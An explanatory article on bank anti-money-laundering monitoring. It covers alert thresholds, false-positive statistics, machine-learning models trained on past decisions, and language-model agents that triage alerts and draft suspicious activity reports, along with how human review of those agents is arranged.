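Banks have a reasonable case for considering their limited number of reviewers when they set a threshold. At 45 minutes each, the 800 alerts in the example would take about 600 hours a month, roughly the work of four people. If the bank doesn't have them, the alerts will wait in a queue, along with more serious ones behind them. Protiviti warns that many false positives delay investigations and eventually lead to missed reporting deadlines. Reviewers who rush through a backlog may also close alerts they should have escalated. Losing sixteen reports to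 a higher threshold could be a smaller loss than the reports a hurried team would miss.

US guidance leaves some room for this argument. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. It tells examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels", and "solely" implies that staffing can be one consideration. Protiviti also lists staffing among the things to weigh when testing a new threshold.

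The argument against basing a threshold on staffing is that a hiring freeze doesn't make a bank's customers less likely to launder money. The reasoning can also become circular. A high threshold produces few alerts, the low count suggests that the team is big enough, and the team's size then becomes a reason to keep the threshold high. The same FFIEC procedure that contains the word "solely" also tells examiners to verify that the bank has enough staff to review its alerts. Regulators have acted against banks in this area, including U.S. Bank over alert caps and TD Bank over payment-app thresholds.

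As proposed, the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* would have prohibited banks from changing their monitoring programs on the grounds that they lacked the resources to review the alerts. The department deleted that prohibition from the final rule in June 2016. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the final version made some concessions to industry comments. It still requires banks to fund a program that meets the rule and to employ qualified people to run it, so the deletion didn't allow them to monitor only as much as they could afford.

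The better argument is that capacity should affect the order and timing of reviews, and that the bank should record any effect on the threshold as a temporary compromise. The invented bank would record that it raised the threshold to $50,000 because it was four reviewers short, that it expects to lose about 16 reports a month, and that it will reconsider the threshold once it has hired them. A bank might be reluctant to put that in writing, but if it records only that customers below $50,000 are low risk, it gives a reason for which it has no evidence.

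### Are 95% of alerts really false positives?

Articles about bank monitoring often claim that about 95% of alerts are false positives, a figure that is plausible but poorly sourced. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) repeats it as an average. Tariq works at the Dutch bank ING, but the paper cites a blog post rather than bank data. The post, *The most mind-blowing money laundering statistics of 2023* (Bonderud, 2022), was written for a company that sells identity checks. Its text, as updated in January 2026, contains neither the figure nor a method for calculating it.

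Older versions of the false-positive figure don't lead to a measurement either. Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018) says that more than 95% of alerts are closed as false positives in the first stage of review and that about 98% never lead to a SAR. The author, a consultant whose firm advised banks on money laundering, gives no source for either number. Furst (2017) gave a range of 90% to 95% in a guest post for a monitoring-software vendor and credited it to the accounting firm PwC.

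ACAMS's *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), a survey by an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, found that less than 10% of alerts typically led to investigations. Sanction Scanner cites a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group in which 2% to 4% of alerts justified a SAR. Both figures imply that most alerts don't lead to a SAR, but they measure different things. An alert can lead to an investigation without leading to a SAR, so a bank could report that 90% or 98% of the same alerts were unproductive, depending on whether it counted investigations or SARs.

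The word "false" is also misleading. PwC's (2019) flow chart of the monitoring process shows that an alert considered not suspicious is "treated as a false positive" and discounted with no further work. A false positive in this sense is an alert that a reviewer closed, without anyone having established that the customer was innocent. The two alerts that UBS reviewers closed on the professor who had moved to Russia would have counted as false positives, although the firm later filed a SAR on the wires.

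The term "false positive" has a firmer meaning in sanctions screening, the subject of The Global Treasurer's *False positives* (2015). Screening software compares names with a list, and a reviewer can often establish from a date of birth or a passport that the customer is not the person listed. Transaction monitoring has no equivalent check, so false-positive figures from the two activities shouldn't be compared.

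Statisticians use "false positive rate" differently, to mean the share of innocent cases that a test flags. At the invented bank's original threshold, 1,924 of 2,000 alerts (96%) didn't lead to a SAR. Those 1,924 alerts amount to less than 4% of all the customer-months that weren't reportable. When reportable activity is rare, even a rule that flags few innocent customers will produce mostly false alerts, so a 95% share of false alerts doesn't by itself show that the rule is bad or that a bank could safely raise its threshold.

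## What changes when a model learns from past decisions?

A trained model flags customers who resemble those the bank acted on before, so the bank's closed alerts and filed reports shape its future alerts. Past mistakes carry over too. UBS reviewers closed two alerts on the professor who had moved to Russia, and a model trained on those decisions would have learned to treat such wires as innocent.

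### From past cases to a score

Developers start with features, which they record in a row for each customer and month. These might include the cash deposited, the number of new payees, and how far both figures differ from the customer's previous year. Each row also has a label, which might be 1 if that month's activity led to a SAR and 0 if it didn't. A large bank has millions of these rows, and nearly all of them are labeled 0.

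One common training method, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees. The first tree might split customers at $30,000 of cash, then at five new payees, and give each group a score. Each later tree corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. Because positive cases are rare, a model could be right more than 99% of the time by flagging no one, so developers usually give those cases extra weight.

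Jensen and Iosifidis (2022), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, a research review, write the finished model's score and cut-off as:

**F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), with an alert whenever F(x) ≥ ε**

Here *x* stands for the features, *F(x)* for the estimated probability that *y* is 1, and *ε* for the cut-off. They define *y* = 1 to mean that a transaction *should* be reported for money laundering. A bank's records show only which transactions someone *did* report, and most of the trouble with trained monitoring comes from treating those as the transactions that should be reported.

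Google Cloud's monitoring product, AML AI, gives each of a bank's customers a monthly score between 0 and 1. The *AML AI glossary* warns against reading this score as the probability of money laundering. The cut-off score for investigation can depend on staffing, as a dollar threshold can. To test a model, a bank can enter the approximate number of investigations it performs each month, and the software shows the matching cut-off. In an example in Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model*, 5,000 investigations a month correspond to a cut-off of 0.42, and 8,000 to 0.30.

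### Which outcome counts as suspicious?

Nobody has to write a definition of suspicion for a trained model, because the label serves as one. Banks have four main candidates.

| Label | What a positive case means | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert escalated | A first reviewer thought it needed more work | Plentiful, and available within days | Counts cases that an investigator later dismissed |
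| SAR filed | The bank decided to report | Closest to the legal duty | Includes reports filed out of caution |
| Account closed | The bank ended the relationship | Picks out cases the bank acted on | Omits customers whom the bank reported but kept |
| Crime confirmed | A court or authority established an offense | Closest to actual laundering | Rare, and often years late |

A reviewer might escalate the alert on the dental practice that forwarded a freight company's $60,000, and the bank might file a SAR but keep the dentist as a customer. If no prosecutor brings a case, the practice is a positive example under the first two labels and a negative one under the other two.

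AML AI's documentation favors account closure as the training label. In Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, a positive case is an investigation that leads to the customer's exit, and a negative case is one that ends without an exit. Google Cloud's *AML input data model* requires banks to supply the start and end of each investigation and any exit, but not SARs. Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* mentions training on "customer exit or suspicious activity report (SAR) data", so a bank may have some choice. Under the exit definition, though, the model would be trained on the dentist as an example of an innocent customer.

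A vendor can also revise the definition of suspicious activity. Google Cloud's *Engine versions* lists an "improved labeling methodology" in a version released in November 2023. Installing such an update may change which of a bank's past customers count as suspicious, even if the bank changes none of its scenarios.

SARs are the most natural label, but they contain errors in both directions. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on simulating laundering data, points out that investigators who see many false positives may flag a transaction out of caution, and may also close a case they should have reported. Banks seldom learn of these errors because authorities give little feedback. Experience may not help much. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) cites research in which experienced professionals assessed laundering risk no better than novices when their assessments were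 compared with court outcomes.

Confirmed crimes would be a better label, but banks know of too few. Few cases reach court, and banks rarely hear about convictions promptly. A model trained only on convictions would also learn which crimes the police had time to pursue.

### Treating unusual as suspicious

Anomaly detection can work without labels. It flags activity that differs from the majority, so in effect "suspicious" means "unusual." One version, the autoencoder, compresses each customer's features into a few numbers and then rebuilds the originals from them. The rebuilt features are less accurate for rare patterns than for common ones, so the size of the error can serve as a score. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study that used this method on 819,990 Brazilian export firms and flagged 20 as high risk.

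This is close to the part of the legal test about what a customer would normally do, but the software can't assess the customer's explanation. A customer who inherits a house will look very unusual, while a launderer who runs cash through a restaurant in plausible amounts may look ordinary.

*Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) reported that this second problem made detection without labels impossible in its data, because illicit transactions were hidden among licit ones. A more recent test also suggests that detection is harder without labels. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, ran three anomaly detectors on synthetic payments, setting each to raise about one alert per 10,000 transactions. About 27% of the autoencoder's alerts were laundering, compared with 16% and less than 1% for the other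 two detectors. A supervised model, set to raise about half as many alerts, reached 89%. The autoencoder fell short of this even though it had trained only on transactions known to be innocent, an advantage no bank could give it.

Anomaly scores can still be useful as one feature among many. When Tariq and Hassani added them to basic transaction data in one synthetic dataset, their model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, rose from 0 to 31%. The anomaly scores raised F1 by less than a tenth of a percentage point when added to a model that already had detailed features about networks of accounts.

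As with thresholds, the result depends on the comparison group people choose. A student who receives $4,000 from abroad stands out among local students but not among international ones.

### Replacing scenarios or sorting their alerts

Some models score every customer and replace the scenarios. Others score only the alerts that scenarios have already raised, and either rank them for reviewers or suppress those with low scores. Google Cloud sells AML AI for both purposes, writing that it "replaces or complements" older monitoring. Tariq and Hassani designed their model as a second stage that corrects mistakes in the output of a rule-based system, so that analysts have less to review.

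A model that only sorts alerts can't find laundering that the scenarios missed. In the test by Nahimana and Gaba, simple rules flagged 525 of about 1,697 laundering transactions, so even a perfect model sorting those alerts would have found at most 31% of the total.

Ranking alerts and suppressing them also carry different risks. A low-ranked alert may wait for months, but a reviewer can still open it. If the bank lets the model suppress low-scoring alerts by closing them automatically, no reviewer sees them unless the bank samples them. Suppression therefore works like a higher threshold, and the bank needs the same below-the-line testing to find out what it misses.

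A model that learns only from past alerts has no examples from the far larger group of customers that no scenario flagged, so it may score them badly if the bank later uses it on everyone. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) examined this choice of training data in an early study, *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*. Using data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, they trained a model on ordinary transactions, transactions that the bank's alert system had flagged, and cases that the bank had reported.

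When Jullum and colleagues did their study, developers commonly left alerts that reviewers had investigated but not reported out of the training data. The study found that this can make a model worse, as can leaving out ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated. Their model outperformed the bank's existing approach on a measure they had designed for the comparison. Two of the five authors worked at the bank, DNB.

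### How a model can score 89% and miss more than half the cases

A bank learns the outcome only for customers it chose to examine, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a bank's customers launder money in two ways. In typology A, they structure cash deposits. In typology B, students let strangers move money through their accounts for a fee. Each typology has 1,000 true cases in a year, but the bank has labeled 600 cases of A and only 10 of B because it designed its old rules for cash.

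The bank's developers now compare two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of B caught | 0% | 60% |
| Labeled cases caught | 540 of 610 (89%) | 426 of 610 (70%) |
| True cases caught | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) |

The bank can calculate only the third row, so it will probably choose Model 1, which is worse. B makes up half of the laundering but less than 2% of the labels, so a model can miss all of it and still score almost as well. The test also penalizes Model 2 for catching B, because 594 of the 600 cases of B that it catches have no label and look like false positives.

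Google Cloud's version of this measure, "observed recall", is the share of customers with a positive label, such as those the bank has stopped serving, that the model would have identified as high risk. It can't include anyone the bank failed to notice.

Suppose the bank installs Model 1 and switches off its old rules, and there are another 1,000 cases of each typology the next year. The model flags 900 cases of A, reviewers report them all, and nobody examines B. When the developers retrain the model on both years, they have 1,500 labeled cases of A and still only 10 of B, so B's share of the labels has fallen from 1.6% to 0.7%. If they test the model on the second year alone, it scores 100% because the only labeled cases are the ones it flagged. Through this feedback loop, the bank has in practice stopped looking for B, although nobody decided that it should.

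Google Cloud's *Generate a model* suggests that banks consider retraining every month, which keeps a model current but also feeds its own results back into it sooner. Past decisions can also become features. In October 2024, Google Cloud added features that identify customers who have sent money to, or received it from, customers the bank has exited. This is reasonable because launderers deal with one another. But if the bank closed an account by mistake, the error may raise the scores of that customer's landlord and employer. *AMLgentex* can simulate a similar error by randomly mislabeling accounts near known launderers.

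### Ways to find what the labels leave out

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of customers the model didn't flag, which can uncover typologies that nobody was looking for. But this takes a lot of labor. Suppose the invented bank has a million customers. Model 1 misses 1,100 cases a year, so 1,000 random reviews would find about one of them. Collecting 50 examples of B this way would take about 50,000 reviews. At 45 minutes each, that is roughly 20 years of one person's work.

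A small random sample is therefore better for checking whether the bank has a very large blind spot than for collecting training examples. To collect them, the bank can review a group that someone already has reason to worry about, such as students whose accounts receive money and empty within hours. AML AI has a separate code for "exploratory" alerts, which a bank raises for reasons other than risk alone, such as improving the model. Another approach, active learning, lets the algorithm pick the cases whose labels would improve the model most, often those with the least certain predictions. That saves reviewing time, but a model that confidently gives every case of B a low score may never select one for review.

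Positive-unlabeled learning changes the training instead. It treats a customer without a positive label as unknown, and not as innocent. In its simplest form, it assumes that the bank labels every true case with the same probability, *c*. Then:

**P(labeled | x) = c × P(true case | x)**

Dividing the model's scores by *c* turns the chance of a label into the chance of a true case. At the invented bank, *c* would be 610/2,000, or 30.5%, which gives about 1,967 cases of A and 33 of B. The total is right, but the mix is badly wrong because the bank labeled 60% of A and 1% of B. Dividing every score by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so the same customers stay at the top of the list. A better correction needs a separate rate for each typology, but to calculate the rate for B, the bank would have to know how much of B it was missing.

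The same idea can help investigators in a more modest way. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 335 suppliers to a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had identified 23 as colluders, and the researchers treated the rest as innocent when training a model. They reasoned that if the model classed an uninvestigated supplier as a colluder, that supplier might be a hidden one. Apparent false positives were therefore leads that someone still had to follow up.

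Testing each typology separately would reveal the problem with Model 1, which catches 90% of A and none of the 10 in B. Google Cloud added recall for each typology to AML AI in December 2024. The bank first has to record which typology each case involved, and the results are unreliable for rare typologies. In one example from Google Cloud's documentation, the model finds three of the four customers labeled with a typology. Its recall is 75%, but finding one more or one fewer would change that to 100% or 50%. A bank that has never labeled a case of some typology gets no score for it. The bank can add invented cases, but these test only the version of the scheme that its staff imagined.

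Drift monitoring looks for changes over time that make a model less reliable. AML AI reports how much the distribution of each group of features has shifted since training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much data is missing. Google Cloud recommends that banks watch these numbers for several months to learn their normal variation, then set limits for action. This can reveal a broken data feed or a sudden move to instant payments, but not that B was missing from the start. It may also miss that reviewers have become stricter, because a change in their decisions doesn't change the features. Retraining on the new decisions would then build the stricter standard into the model.

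### What two 2026 studies can and can't show

Goldar and colleagues give an unusually full account of how a company's decisions become labels. They used claims from January 2020 to December 2025 at Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, where Goldar works. Criminals can launder money by insuring stolen goods and then claiming for damage to them, so that the payout looks legitimate. The researchers wanted to flag such claims before Fremtind paid them.

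The researchers' laundering class contained 148 claims that Fremtind had denied and reported to the authorities. They also had 1,582 claims that the insurer had concluded were fraud, and 1,800 that it had investigated for fraud but closed for lack of evidence. For the legitimate class, they took one claim per customer from about 2.5 million claims that nobody had investigated. The model received 66 features, all available as soon as a customer registered a claim. The researchers always trained it on earlier claims and tested it on later ones, as an insurer would have to.

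They judged each model with what they call the Budget-Weighted Capture Rate:

**BWCR = 0.25 × Recall@2% + 0.50 × Recall@4% + 0.25 × Recall@6%**

Recall@2% is the share of all laundering cases that appear among the 2% of claims with the highest scores. If the top 2%, 4% and 6% contained 50%, 65% and 75% of the cases, the BWCR would be about 64%, compared with about 4% for a random ordering. Fremtind considers 2% to 6% of claims a realistic range for its staff to review.

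The choice of label made a large difference. A model trained only on the laundering cases captured 53%, and one that kept laundering and fraud as separate classes captured 58%. A model that treated all investigated claims as positive, including ordinary fraud, captured 65%. This broader label probably helped because 148 examples are very few and the two offenses share patterns. Fraud cases that Fremtind had never investigated for laundering therefore helped determine which customers the model ranked as likely launderers.

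These results are averages across test periods with only 29 laundering cases each, and the best model's result ranged from 57% to 74%. The last test period had about 172,000 claims, so reviewing the highest-ranked 4% would mean nearly 6,900 reviews to find around 19 laundering cases, along with some fraud. Goldar and colleagues report that the model beat Fremtind's existing rules, but the insurer did not disclose the margin.

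The label "later reported to authorities" records what Fremtind, the insurer, decided. The model can identify many of the claims that Fremtind would later deny and report, and can do so early and with limited staff. The label can't show how many of those customers were laundering money, or how many launderers received payouts. The researchers searched a public database of Norwegian court decisions and found no prosecution for money laundering in any of the reported cases.

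The cases behind the label also vary widely. In one, an $80,000 sports car had an altered chassis number, and its electronics pointed to a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed for a $2,000 television that an associated company had bought, and couldn't show that the company had properly transferred it. The model treats both as positive cases. The number of positive cases also depended partly on what investigators were looking for at the time. Goldar and colleagues adjusted the mix of legitimate claims by period so that the model wouldn't learn to recognize the years when investigators were busy.

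Nahimana and Gaba, by contrast, had complete labels but no data from real customers. They designed their system for mobile money in Rwanda but trained and tested it on SAML-D, a synthetic dataset of about 9.5 million transactions. Its creators built in 17 laundering typologies, which account for about 0.1% of the transactions.

The simple rules found 525 laundering transactions and raised about 152,000 false alerts. The supervised model found 64 and raised 8 false alerts. Most of that reduction in false alerts comes from a very strict cut-off, at which the model missed 96% of the laundering. The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison. The 5% of transactions that the model scored highest contained 34% of the laundering, which works out at about 580 cases from 71,000 alerts. The model could therefore find slightly more laundering than the rules did with less than half as many alerts.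 This is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the drop from 152,000 false alerts to 8.

Researchers can count the misses exactly in synthetic data, which no bank can do with its own data, but only because the creators of the synthetic data decided in advance what laundering looks like. A good score shows that a model can recover those 17 patterns, but is little evidence that it would catch other schemes. The dataset also lacks the errors of real reporting, and its simulated criminals don't adapt when the model catches them. Nahimana and Gaba acknowledge these limits and say their numbers don't represent how the system would perform in Rwanda. The model's performance was nearly steady across three parts of the test period, but the whole dataset covers only about ten months of simulated time, which is too short to show drift over several years.

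### Who produced HSBC's figures?

HSBC is the best-known bank to use a trained model as its main monitoring system. It developed the system, called Dynamic Risk Assessment, with Google and piloted it in 2021. The research firm Celent's case study *HSBC*, which Google hosts, says the system went into production in the United Kingdom in late 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore a year later.

The published results all come from HSBC, but they describe different things. Google Cloud (2023) announced that HSBC had found it could detect two to four times more "true positive risk". HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports detecting two to four times more "financial crime", with 60% fewer false positive cases. HSBC's article on the Google Cloud blog refers to "suspicious activity" and 60% fewer alerts.

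*How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O’Donogue, 2025) reports that Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, told a conference that the bank had found more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as with its old rules. If the other figures for "financial crime" count the same thing, they measure activity that HSBC decided to report.

The reported improvement is large. If 100 alerts used to produce 4 SARs, 60% fewer alerts and twice as many SARs would mean 8 SARs from 40 alerts, a rise in yield from 4% to 20%. But none of these statements includes the number of SARs before and after, or the number of reportable cases the system still misses, and no outside body has published a test of the figures. HSBC evidently values the results, since HSBC (2026) announced a new multi-year partnership with Google Cloud that covers financial crime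 risk management.

### Do models redefine suspicion?

AML AI can't train without a record of past investigations and their outcomes, so a bank tells it what to look for through thousands of earlier decisions. HSBC writes on Google Cloud's blog that the system recognizes suspicious activity "on its own, without us telling it what to look for", which is true only in the sense that nobody has to write a rule for each pattern.

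A model that learns from the bank's own labels and only sorts the alerts that old scenarios raise mostly reproduces the reviewers' past decisions. It may be faster and more consistent than the reviewers, but it still looks for the same patterns and has the same blind spots.

A model that scores every customer can also flag people whom no scenario would have caught. Suppose reviewers used to report small shops that paid many new suppliers abroad, but saw only those that also deposited a lot of cash. The model may find similar shops that never handle cash. If the reviewers report those too, the bank has applied its old standard to more customers. HSBC's additional SARs could well be of this kind, and according to Celent's case study, the system identifies new typologies. Outsiders could check this only if a bank published examples.

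The standard itself changes when someone changes the label, for instance from SARs to account closures, or adds fraud cases as Goldar and colleagues did. A bank can record and defend those choices. The feedback loop is more worrying because it can change what the bank looks for without anyone choosing to. None of this changes the legal test, and a bank that never examines typology B must still report any such case it has reason to suspect.

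To find out whether its reviewers' standard has changed, a bank can take a few hundred cases from before the model arrived, remove the original decisions, and ask today's reviewers to judge them without seeing the model's score. If they report about the same cases as their predecessors did, any rise in SARs probably comes from better detection. If they report cases that the bank used to close, the meaning of "suspicious" has changed, and the next model will learn the new standard from their decisions.

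## What does a language model decide when it reviews alerts?

A language model can review alerts without first learning from a bank's past cases, unlike a scoring model trained on labels. The bank gives it an alert and written instructions, and it returns a recommendation to close or escalate, with reasons. A first reviewer used to make that judgment. Now the people who write the instructions and the company that built the model help decide what counts as suspicious.

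### From alert to draft

For the alert on the dental practice that received $60,000 from a freight company, software first collects the customer's profile, the transactions, the bank's procedures and perhaps some similar old cases. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model then produces a structured record. It contains a recommendation (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a short rationale that cites numbered pieces of evidence, a list of missing or contrary evidence, and suggested next steps. A separate program checks that the cited evidence exists and that the amounts and dates match. If either check fails, the model generates the record again.

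An agent, which is a language model that can use software tools over several steps, also chooses what to look up. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace laundered cryptocurrency, writes each step as:

**aₜ = π_θ(g, D, Hₜ₋₁)**

Here *aₜ* is the agent's next action, either a search or a final answer. The written guidance is *g*, the tool descriptions are *D*, and *H* is the task plus whatever the agent has found so far. The language model is *π_θ*. At a bank, compliance staff would usually write *g*, while an outside vendor would supply *π_θ*. The choice of searches matters because a fact that the agent never looks up can't affect the outcome. If the agent doesn't check who owns the freight company, its rationale may be accurate about everything in the file but omit an important fact.

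Other systems draft the SAR. In *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), conventional machine-learning models first rank the likely types of crime. A planning agent then picks specialist agents to examine, for example, country risk or the customer's messages, and another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A writing agent drafts the narrative, a checking agent compares it with the data, and an investigator edits the result.

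### Where the definition of suspicion sits

The prompt, which contains the model's instructions, is the easiest part to inspect. If the instruction is to close an alert when the file contains a plausible explanation, the model would close the alert on the dentist who told the branch about selling a relative's boat. If the instruction is to close an alert only when documents support the explanation, that alert would stay open until the sale papers arrive. Both are defensible readings of "no reasonable explanation", and an engineer could change one into the other while tidying up the wording.

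The bank's procedures also affect the model's decision, but only the parts the model is given. Torres and colleagues store policies and typologies as short dated documents, and a search step picks the relevant ones for each alert. They had to set the search to favor the latest version, because otherwise the model might apply a policy the bank had already replaced.

When a language model is given old cases as examples, it can repeat the decisions made in them. If the search returns five student accounts and reviewers closed all five, those examples may lead the model to recommend closing the sixth. A bank can therefore keep missing the same suspicious activity even if no one trained a model on the old decisions. An analyst's corrections can also affect later cases. The software vendor Taktile advertises that analysts can give feedback that "shapes how agents handle similar cases over time",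 so an analyst who thinks they are fixing one case may be changing the standard for many others.

The rest comes from what the model learned in training, which the bank did not write and cannot read. A November 2026 study gives some idea of how much this contributes.

### JevRisk: rating customers without labels

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Jev, a language model that answers a yes/no question with a probability, could rate customers' laundering risk "zero-shot", meaning without labeled examples. The data were synthetic records of 195,789 customers from the Canadian bank Scotiabank, with 2.82% rated high risk.

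Ordinary code first checked each customer for eight red flags, such as two or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. Some of the thresholds came from Canadian reporting rules and others from percentiles, so choosing a number hadn't gone away. Jev then received the flags, a summary of the customer's activity, and their age, occupation and years with the bank. It answered two questions, and the researchers multiplied the answers:

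**Risk score = P(the occupation is high risk) × P(the customer is high risk)**

Neither question defines high risk, so Jev has to rely on its training for that definition and for what is normal in a given job. For example, two customers had the same red flag for wires abroad. A teacher who had received one small wire scored 0.002, while an unemployed customer who sent out five times as much money as came in scored 0.041.

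The researchers compared methods on 4,000 customers, half of them high risk. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who is high risk scores above a randomly chosen one who isn't, so guessing would give 0.5. They also estimated how many high-risk customers a bank would find by reviewing the top 5% of each ranking.

| Method | Labeled customers used | AUC | High-risk customers found in the top 5% |
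|---|---|---|---|
| Counting red flags | None | 0.830 | 37.7% |
| Isolation forest (anomaly detection) | None | 0.898 | 46.4% |
| JevRisk | None | 0.923 | 49.3% |
| TabPFN (a model pretrained on tables) | 300 | 0.905 | 54.1% |
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 0.923 | 63.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 38,712 | 0.957 | 76.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that JevRisk performs as well as or better than models trained on about a thousand labels. That is fair for AUC, but a bank reviews only the top of the list, and there TabPFN did better with just 300 labeled customers, about eight of them high risk. JevRisk's small lead over anomaly detection in the top 5% could be due to chance. But scoring all 195,789 customers with JevRisk would cost only about $9, which could make it useful for a new product or a small bank with few past cases.

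The occupation question alone reached an AUC of 0.840, slightly better than counting all eight red flags. This may be partly because the bank also uses occupation in its own rating. In a parallel test on loan applications, Jev also rated applicants as higher risk when their occupation was blank, and the researchers had to replace those answers with a typical value. They didn't test for bias, and they warn that occupation may stand in for gender, age or ethnicity.

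The study measures agreement with a bank's risk rating, not detection of crime. It also tests customer ratings, which are a step removed from decisions to close alerts. Because the synthetic transactions have no dates, the study can't show whether Jev would detect money moving unusually fast.

### How an update changes decisions

A bank often reaches a language model through a vendor's online service. If the vendor installs a new version, the model's answers can change even when the prompt, scenarios and thresholds stay the same. In the formula from *AMLBench*, only *π_θ* is different. Yang and colleagues warn that Jev's outputs can change in this way.

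They didn't compare versions of Jev, but they did give three other models the same files and questions. Those models' AUCs on the laundering task ranged from 0.873 to 0.921. The size of the answers also differed between models. For loan applicants with a stated occupation, the median answer to the occupation question was 0.14 from Jev and 0.245 from Qwen3.5-9B. A lender that flagged every answer above 0.2 would have flagged fewer than half of those applicants with Jev and more than half with Qwen. Two versions of one model may well differ less than these two models do.

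Overall statistics can hide changes between two versions of a model. Suppose the old version closes 800 of 1,000 alerts, and the new one escalates 60 of those 800 but closes 60 that the old one escalated. The closure rate is still 80%, although the recommendation changed for 120 alerts. To catch this, a bank can run a fixed set of old alerts through both versions and have people read every case where the recommendation changed. US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so banks largely have to design such tests themselves. A 2026 preprint by Chincholikar and Chawla, which Yang and colleagues cite, examines the related problem of how false positives in transaction screening vary with the choice of model.

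### Agreement with analysts or detection of crime?

Naik and colleagues, whom the JevRisk paper cites on SAR drafting, report that their drafts were 70% complete and saved investigators around 61% of their time. Both figures come from six investigators at a financial technology company who rated the drafts from 1 to 5, and nobody measured how long the work took. The researchers divided the average ratings by five, so 3.06 for efficiency became a 61% time saving. With this method, a rating of 1 from every investigator would have become a 20% time saving.

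They first tried prompting models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 directly with real case data. On complicated cases, the models invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything, and checking the drafts took all the time the models had saved. Current models are far more capable, so the failure rate from those tests is out of date, but an investigator still has to check a draft to know whether anything in it is invented.

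Torres and colleagues tested recommendations on alerts. Their main dataset, SynthAML, contains 20,000 synthetic alerts modeled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, which introduced SynthAML, describes bank officers who dismiss or report each alert, so a model scores well by reproducing that kind of decision. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator with planted laundering patterns, where the correct answers are known but someone invented them.

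A language model given only the alert and the transactions did worse than conventional machine learning, with an F1 score of 0.41 against 0.51 for gradient boosting. Adding retrieved evidence and extra checks raised its score to 0.62, the highest in the study. Even then, 47% of its escalations were wrong according to the dataset's labels, and it failed to escalate 25% of the alerts labeled suspicious.

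Sanctions screening gives clearer results because there is usually a right answer. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, found that language models cut false positives by 92% and raised detection by 11% compared with the best conventional name-matching software. This is good evidence that the models can match names and addresses, but little evidence about whether they can judge the purpose of a payment.

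Language models can also produce the labels. *RiskTagger* (2025) describes an agent that labeled 221 accounts linked to the hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit as high-risk, 284 as medium-risk and 741 as low-risk. If developers train a detection model on labels like these, they are measuring it against another model's judgments.

### Who looks at the closed alerts?

Banks have started using AI agents to review alerts, but they publish little about which decisions the agents make and which are left to people. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the Omaha bank says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The bank could save that much time whether a person decides every case or only the difficult ones.

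BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first banks to work with an agent from the banking technology company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic. According to A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*, the agent gathers evidence, compares activity with known typologies and brings higher-risk cases to investigators. This description leaves open whether people also review the other cases, or a sample of them, which matters more than their review of the higher-risk ones.

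Vendors are more explicit, but they describe different roles for their agents. RegTech Analyst's *How AI agents are cutting costs in AML operations* describes WorkFusion agents that assess whether a matter should be escalated, then pass the results to a person for final review. Taktile says its agents close low-risk false positives by themselves and people see the high-risk alerts. An unnamed executive at a large bank, quoted in KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance*, says a computer "cannot be the last actor" on a SAR decision. But if an agent closes an alert at the first stage, the bank may never reach a SAR decision.

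The difference is large in practice. The invented bank from earlier had 2,000 alerts a month, 76 of which led to SARs. Suppose an agent closes about 1,900 of the alerts and misses 25% of the reportable cases, as the best system in the study by Torres and colleagues did. If people review only the alerts it escalates, the bank misses 19 reportable cases a month. If they also review a random 100 of the closed alerts, they will find one of the missed cases on average, but in about a third of months they will find none. A person who decides every case could catch all 19, provided they don't simply agree with the agent.

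### Do the reviewers still review?

The best argument for these systems is that they let a bank review more alerts with the same staff. The hypothetical bank raised its threshold because its reviewers could handle only 1,200 alerts a month. If agents halved the time per alert, as FNBO says its agents do, the same reviewers could handle 2,400. The bank could then restore the old threshold and recover the 16 reports a month it was losing. It could also keep the higher threshold and employ half as many reviewers.

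Consistency is another advantage. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes SARs drafted by hand as subjective and inconsistent. The UBS reviewers who closed the alerts on the professor in Russia hadn't looked into public reporting about the new job. A bank can instruct an agent to search the news every time and record what it finds, so that someone can check the findings later.

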